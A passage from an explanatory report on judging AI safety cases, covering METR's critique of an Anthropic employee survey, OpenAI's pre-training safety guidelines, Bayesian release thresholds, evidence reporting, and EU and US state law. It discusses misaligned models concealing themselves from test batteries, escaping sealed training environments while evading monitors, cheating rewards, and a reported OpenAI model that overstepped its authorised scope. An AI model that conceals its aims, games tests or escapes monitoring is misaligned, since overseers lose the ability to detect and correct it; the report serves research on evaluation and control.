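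Employees who all put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as employees who all put it at 0.1%. The survey's title and wording also suggested that it was meant to rule the ability out. Anthropic followed up individually with the five employees who initially gave higher answers, which METR thought could push answers down. The 16 colleagues are also not independent sources if they share the same experience of the same model.

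Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The second and third steps also had gaps. METR thought AI research would probably be automated first, but wanted an argument for this. It also pointed out that AI systems could greatly speed up progress without automating everything, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

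METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. If it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Its agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but does little to support Anthropic's argument for it. A developer could not expect the same survey to justify the next model.

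Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review. If companies used such vetoes to suppress critical reviews, favourable ones would be weak evidence. METR published its criticisms without redactions. It had also been free to say it was conducting a review, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

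### Safety cases before training

A model can cause harm during training, so a safety argument made only at release can come too late. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

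The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding cheating, hide the model's reasoning from automated graders, and track how often models recognise tests, blocking further training if the rate exceeds set limits. They should also attack their own sealed environments to find gaps and store records where agents cannot alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate safety argument for deployment.

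Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. If three reviewers each had an independent 70% chance of stopping an unsafe run, only 2.7% of unsafe runs would go ahead. But all three would be reading the same document, and if it left out the relevant fault, they might all approve the run.

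In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now used several layers of protection so that it depended less on any one of them. It relies more on sealed environments and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has broader access. This weighting is sensible because a safety case written before training cannot rely on tests of the finished model.

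How much monitoring adds to a sealed environment depends on whether the two tend to fail together. Suppose a model escapes the environment in one run in 100, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If the failures are independent, one run in 1,000 ends in an undetected escape. If models skilled enough to escape also evade the monitor half the time, one run in 200 does. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its training environment. Running those attempts with the monitors on would measure the combined failure rate directly, but only for models that try as hard as they can.

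thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought that full implementation would be a great improvement. In December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

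### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby are cautious about attaching probabilities to safety cases, even though their method allows it. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby advise using such figures mainly for less critical systems. Readers can mistake a result such as 59.9% for a measurement when it was calculated by multiplying ten numbers that someone guessed.

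Multiplying the confidence in each step can also make a more careful argument look weaker. A developer who states one broad claim with 90% confidence appears more certain than one who breaks it into ten steps at 95% each and gets 60%, though the second developer may just have noticed more ways to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an assessor may raise the figure by hand to reward the more thorough argument. Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

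Barrett and colleagues propose making the inputs more reproducible by asking several language models to act as a panel of experts. This would let other people repeat the process and read the panel's reasons. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that an estimate is right.

An argument that uses words instead of numbers still relies on guesses. Anthropic's survey offered a verbal category that covered everything from 0% to 50%, and METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had good reasons for using words, but their readers cannot tell whether "moderate confirmation" means a likelihood ratio of 3 or 30.

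Stating probabilities also lets others check whether a developer is overconfident. If a developer gives 95% confidence to each of 40 independent sub-claims, about two should be false. If that confidence were justified, six or more would be false only 1.4% of the time, so finding that many would be good evidence of overconfidence. Nobody could run this check on 40 claims described only as "well supported". The check works only for claims that someone later settles, such as whether a monitor was running or a sealed environment stayed sealed, and it is of little use for claims such as the absence of hidden aims.

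The objection to false precision is therefore a good reason to publish ranges rather than single figures, along with the assumptions about dependence. If a developer can say only that its confidence in each of ten sub-claims is between 90% and 99%, its confidence that all ten are true is between 35% and 90% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as zero if they are not. Publishing such a wide range may embarrass the developer, but readers can see from it that the argument needs more work and can calculate how much each improvement would help.

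## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

An assessor who has estimated the probability that a model is misaligned still has to decide whether it is low enough to release the model. That depends on how bad it would be to release a misaligned model or withhold an aligned one.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose that releasing a misaligned model would cost *C*₁ on average, and that needlessly delaying a benign one would cost *C*₂. If *p* is the probability of misalignment, the expected cost of release is *p* × *C*₁ and the expected cost of delay is (1 − *p*) × *C*₂. Release costs no more than delay when

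*p*/(1 − *p*) ≤ *C*₂/*C*₁ = 1/*L*

The left side is the posterior odds of misalignment. Kaur derives the same rule and calls *L* the loss ratio. If releasing a misaligned model would be 40 times as bad as a needless delay, the odds have to be 1 to 40 or lower.

Dividing by the prior odds shows how strong the evidence has to be:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × prior odds)

In Kaur's example, a regulator with a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. With the running example's prior odds of 1 to 9, the same regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.09 or lower.

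The table applies the rule to the running example, in which 10% of misaligned models conceal perfectly.

| Evidence | Probability of misalignment | Release is justified if *L* is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9 |
| One clean result, weaker battery | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| One clean result, better battery | 2.3% | 43 |
| Two clean results, better battery | 1.25% | 79 |
| Three clean results, better battery | 1.12% | 89 |
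| Any number of clean results | 1.1% | 90 |

If *L* is above 90, no number of clean results of this kind justifies release, so there would be no point in paying for another battery of the same tests. More realistic tests that halved the share of perfect concealers would raise the limit to 180.

### Costs that the rule handles badly

The loss ratio depends on whose losses count. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $50 million. Releasing a misaligned model would cost the developer $1 billion on average and everyone else $19 billion. If the developer counts only its own losses, *L* is 20, and one clean result from the better battery is enough. If it counts everyone's, *L* is 400, and no number of clean results is enough. (Delay may also cost the public something, which would lower the second figure.)

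There is no agreed measure of how bad some losses would be, such as people permanently losing control of AI systems. Treating such a loss as infinite doesn't help, because the rule would then forbid release if there were any chance of the loss. It would also forbid delay if delay had any chance of letting a less careful company cause the same disaster. A society can avoid measuring the loss by limiting its probability instead, though choosing the limit still involves a judgement about what is worth risking.

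### Standards of proof and numerical targets

Courts also weigh two kinds of error, and each standard of proof implies a loss ratio. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, which makes sense if both errors are equally bad, so *L* is 1. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court needs to be at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure of guilt.

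Either standard would be weak for AI models. In the running example, an untested model has a 90% chance of being benign, which would meet the civil standard and nearly meet Blackstone's. The model could not meet a 99% standard however many test batteries it passed, because clean results can raise the probability to only 98.9%.

Other industries set much stricter targets for serious accidents. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. In the running example, a model that passed the better battery had about a 0.14% chance of causing a serious harm. If that covers a year of use, it is about 14 times the nuclear benchmark.

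AI developers rarely state a comparable number. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. The scores cover only written policies, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

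### Who has to prove what

When nobody can show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, whether it is released depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a model passes the weaker battery of tests. If evaluators have to prove danger, the developer can release the model because nobody found anything wrong. If the developer has to prove safety, the model can't be released, because a fall from 10% to 9.5% does almost nothing to show that it is safe.

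The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that a disaster could do far more harm than a delay, and be harder to reverse. Tests may also miss a danger, so finding none is a poor reason to go ahead. Developers also have more money, staff and access to their models than outside evaluators do, so they can more easily produce the evidence. Drug companies already have to show regulators that a new medicine is safe enough before they can sell it.

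Critics object that nobody knows how to prove a language model safe, so literally requiring proof would ban AI development. A looser requirement might produce thousands of pages of paperwork that had little to do with safety and that only large companies could afford to write. Drug regulators also face criticism for keeping useful medicines from patients.

Even if this objection rules out requiring certainty, a regulator can still require a stated probability. If the regulator set *L* at 50, the required odds would be 1 to 50, and the developer in the running example could reach them with two clean batteries. At an *L* of 1,000, the developer would need another kind of evidence or a safer setting. Until one of these was available, the requirement would in effect be a ban, and people who favour a strict burden of proof should openly accept that consequence.

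### What current rules ask for

The European Union comes closest to putting the burden on developers. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply, though the European Commission describes the code as voluntary.

Companies that sign the code promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its large-scale risks are acceptable. They must allow a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities. Before putting the model on the market, they must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", and can describe a risk as "moderate"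 instead of giving a probability.

California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but it sets no limit on how likely one may be.

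The California law sets standards of proof for disputes with employees, but not for releasing a model. If a whistleblower shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

A developer that breaks its own published policy can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the policies they studied used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to violate.

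New York amended its frontier AI law in March 2026, and it now closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that its aim is more transparency, and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

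Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this duty begins on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a check on compliance, with no equivalent in California or New York. Such an audit can catch a developer that skipped the tests it had promised to run, but a developer can pass even if the tests it promised were too weak to detect a misaligned model.

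### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that rules like these demand claims that behavioural tests cannot verify, such as the claim that a model has no hidden aims. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to check a claim and the access that independent evaluators have. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents for this gap. They coded the California law red because checking its claims would need access that is not widely available to outside evaluators. They coded the EU's rules for advanced general-purpose models amber because special access arrangements could partly close the gap.

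The wording of the California law only partly supports this reading. The law covers the risk of a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, and it requires developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. Hidden aims are relevant to both risks. But the law requires developers to describe their approach and summarise their results, not to establish that a model has no hidden aims. A developer could comply by reporting that it had looked for such aims, found none, and could not rule them out.

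The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that said it had proved its model had no hidden aims might face more legal trouble than one that admitted it could not prove this. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can comply while the gap remains, because they are judging whether outsiders can check a claim, not whether it satisfies the law. They are wrong that the legislature dropped civil penalties from the law.

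Their argument is stronger against the EU code, because a company that signs it must conclude that the risks are acceptable and justify that conclusion. If hidden aims could make a risk unacceptable, the company needs some reason to think they are unlikely, and behavioural tests alone may not provide one. Based on the wording alone, the red rating is easier to justify for the EU code than for the California law.

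Seth and Sankarapu suggest that laws should separate claims about limited abilities, which behavioural tests can often support, from claims that a hidden property is absent. That would be a clear improvement. They also propose a trial in which independent evaluators use a secure computing environment to check three kinds of evidence from a model's internals, then publish the outcome whatever it is. The evidence would come from probes, from altering parts of the network to see whether the behaviour changes, and from comparing the model before and after safety training.

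The trial would cover only claims that an evaluator can test on a fresh set of examples, such as the claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. This is a sensible place to start, but evaluators have no such set of examples for the claim that a model has no hidden aims, so a successful trial would leave the most important part of the gap open.

### When the tests fall short

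A developer whose evidence is too weak for full release can change the deployment setting. This lowers *L* even if it provides no evidence about the model's disposition.

Suppose a serious harm would be 10,000 times as bad as a delay. In the running example, 30% of misaligned models could cause such a harm, and each of those had a one in five chance of doing so, which gives an overall chance of 6%. That makes *L* 600, far above the limit of 90. If the developer removes the model's access to the most sensitive systems and thereby cuts the one in five chance to one in 50, *L* falls to 60 and two clean batteries are enough.

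The restriction has to be tighter if the best concealers are also the most capable models. After two clean batteries, 88% of the remaining misaligned models conceal perfectly. If all of those could cause the harm, *L* would be about 180, and the developer would have to cut the chance to about 1 in 120. The developer should also count the benefits lost by restricting the model.

The EU code lists ways to limit access, such as admitting only vetted users at first, widening access as monitoring results come in, and not offering the model for download at the start. A staged release can expose a model that misbehaves early, before it has many users. A concealing model that is waiting for a better opportunity may behave well at every stage. If it later misbehaved, staging would still limit the damage, provided the developer could withdraw the model, which is impossible once people have their own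 copies.

Delay is worthwhile mainly if the developer uses the time to get a different kind of evidence or to fix a known fault. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI did not need to know why the model overstepped, or be sure that it was misaligned, for this decision to be reasonable. After a flag from the better battery, there is still a 36% chance that the model is benign, but releasing it makes sense only if a needless delay would do at least 1.8 times as much harm as releasing a misaligned model. Few developers could argue that about a model able to do serious harm. Unfavourable results can therefore be enough to decide whether to release a model when favourable results would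 not have been.

The case is also some evidence that a bad result can stop an OpenAI release. If none could, the public would learn nothing about how a model had performed from seeing it on sale. But if a later model passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, readers will need to know whether OpenAI used those tests to train it.

### Reporting a clean result

A report that a model "passed all safety tests" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to apply the rule. Kaur proposes a template of 22 items that developers would complete for each kind of harm. The items include the numbers of trials and harmful answers, what counts as one trial, how closely the results of similar prompts agree, and how often the procedure reaches the right result for dangerous models and for acceptable ones. Developers would also state the loss ratio and prior odds behind their standard of evidence, and the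 strongest claim the test supports. If the harm may be too rare for any practical benchmark to detect, they would have to say so and name the other evidence they rely on.

Most of this requires no new measurement, but few developers publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None gave enough information to judge how independent the trials were. Kaur also wants developers to register in advance the harms they will test for and their decision criteria, so that they cannot redefine success after seeing the results.

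The template mainly covers how often a model produces a harmful output. A report about misalignment also has to cover concealment and any use of the test in training. If the better battery's catch rate came from ten planted faults, its report might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This model, with these tools and users, is probably not misaligned |
| Result | Clean, from one run of the battery |
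| Catch rate | 80%, from 8 of 10 planted faults (95% interval 44% to 97%) |
| False-alarm rate | 5%, with the source of the benign models |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.21 |
| Probability of misalignment before the test | 10%, with a range of 1% to 50% |
| Probability afterwards | 2.3%, with a range of 0.2% to 17% |
| Assumed share of misaligned models that conceal perfectly | 10%, so repeating the test cannot bring the probability below 1.1% |
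| Use in training | Whether anyone trained the model on the test or chose it for its score |
| Decision | The result supports release only if *L* is 43 or less |

The ranges in the table reflect only disagreement about the prior, and uncertainty about the catch rate would widen them. A developer may not want to publish a figure as high as 17%, but a reader who starts from a 50% prior can calculate it from the other entries.

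Readers would still have to trust the entries. Cotra argues that AI companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so auditing those claims is premature. She thinks companies and investigators should first produce and publish much more concrete evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could draw their own conclusions. Outsiders could also judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring a lenient one.

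Full openness is not always possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but did not include the prompts used to analyse the transcripts, and Cotra accepts that companies will need to remove some trade secrets. Publishing a sample of transcripts would help, if the sample is large enough. The EU code requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. If one transcript in ten shows a problem that the scorer missed, five random examples will include no such transcript 59% of the time.
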